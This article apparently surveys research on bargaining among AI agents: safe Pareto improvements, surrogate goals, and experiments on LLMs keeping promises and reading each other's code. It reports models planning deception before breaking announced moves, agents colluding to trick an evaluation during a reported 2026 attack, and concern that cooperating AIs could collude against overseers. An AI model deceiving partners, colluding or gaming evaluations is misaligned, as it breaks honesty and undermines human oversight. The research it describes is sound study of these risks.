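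*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that keep their original demands but can renegotiate if those demands clash. If both are willing, each proposes outcomes that are better for both than the conflict, and they adopt one if their proposals match. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands 50%, while the other demands 80% and would trigger a doomsday device. After renegotiating, they avoid using the device, but both still try to take over.

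Under the conditions that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé set out, neither side ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. If each side demanded 0.6 of the prize, each would get at least 0.4, but the 0.2 that both claimed might still go to waste.

### Why agents might decline

Agents may disagree about which fallback should replace war. One fallback might leave A with 0.45 and B with 0.4, while another might leave A with 0.4 and B with 0.45. Both are better than a war worth 0.2 to each, but the agents could get stuck bargaining over which one to adopt.

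Each side also has to worry that the other will demand more once a clash is less dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to agree to a safe fallback only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. In the demand game, B might want proof that A would have demanded 0.6 anyway. But A's program shows only the demand itself, which A may have chosen because it expected B to agree to a safe fallback.

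Whether surrogate goals prevent fighting may depend on when agents adopt them. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before setting its demands will set them carefully, because it cares whether threats against that goal are carried out. If it sets its demands first and then hands over to a successor with the surrogate goal, it can demand more without fearing the result. Others might therefore refuse to go along with a group's surrogate goals if the group leaves them until after its other commitments.

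Oesterheld has identified another gap in the argument. An agreement can be better for an agent than its usual strategy but worse than some third option. For example, if A could credibly commit to 0.6 before B acted, it might prefer that to any safe fallback.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but that the AIs or their developers could rule these out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from becoming dangerous. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could give the AI permission in advance to change its values if nobody is left to ask, but such an AI would need careful safeguards.

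### How today's AI agents handle promises

Language models let researchers test parts of these proposals. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, a model planned privately, announced a move and then acted. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to, and in the conditions with the most deception, the private plan already included the break in over 90% of cases. The same model could be always honest in one game and almost always deceptive in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced unequal payoffs from the first round on.

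Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether enforcement helps. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, and many routes required chips that only the other player had. The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves and then fail to do so. Across six models and 80 boards, they failed to keep 32% of these promises, with rates from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. (Some failed because they had run out of chips.)

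When the players could negotiate contracts that a computer enforced, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 61% of the time without contracts and 79% with contracts in code, but only 46% with contracts in ordinary language. Players with ordinary-language contracts often cited them as the reason for refusing further trades that they still needed.

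The contracts in code also changed who benefited. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. A more capable negotiator might have demanded something in return for helping. Most models played each board only once under each type of contract, always against themselves, so the results are weak evidence about rivals with different training.

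Conditional commitments also require agents to understand each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Newer models would probably do better on these programs, which were short and written by people to be read, but an AI's own neural network would be far harder to check.

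Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model write programs to play against each other, with each told to be cooperative, to be deceptive or simply to maximise its score. The deceptive agents gained less than one might expect, partly because the cooperative ones wrote defences into their code. When they simulated evolution among the three types, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the score-maximisers always won in a more complicated game about collecting coins.

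Duclaux and colleagues found in their own simulations that programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. They see this as partly a danger, because some safety methods rely on AIs to check one another, and AIs that cooperate too well could collude against the people in charge. They cite reports that AI agents involved in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, worked together to trick an evaluation, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others.

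Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals with 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user. Each scenario had an ordinary version and one in which the threatener would burn money instead. They wanted models to give in to both equally often. Telling a model to do so worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a three-step method in which the model checks whether the threat is to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat if so, and responds to the translation without seeing the original.

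The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. A model with a surrogate goal shouldn't start protecting banknotes when nobody is making a threat. In such situations the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The researchers used models from 2023 and 2024, and they tested only the side receiving the threats, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.
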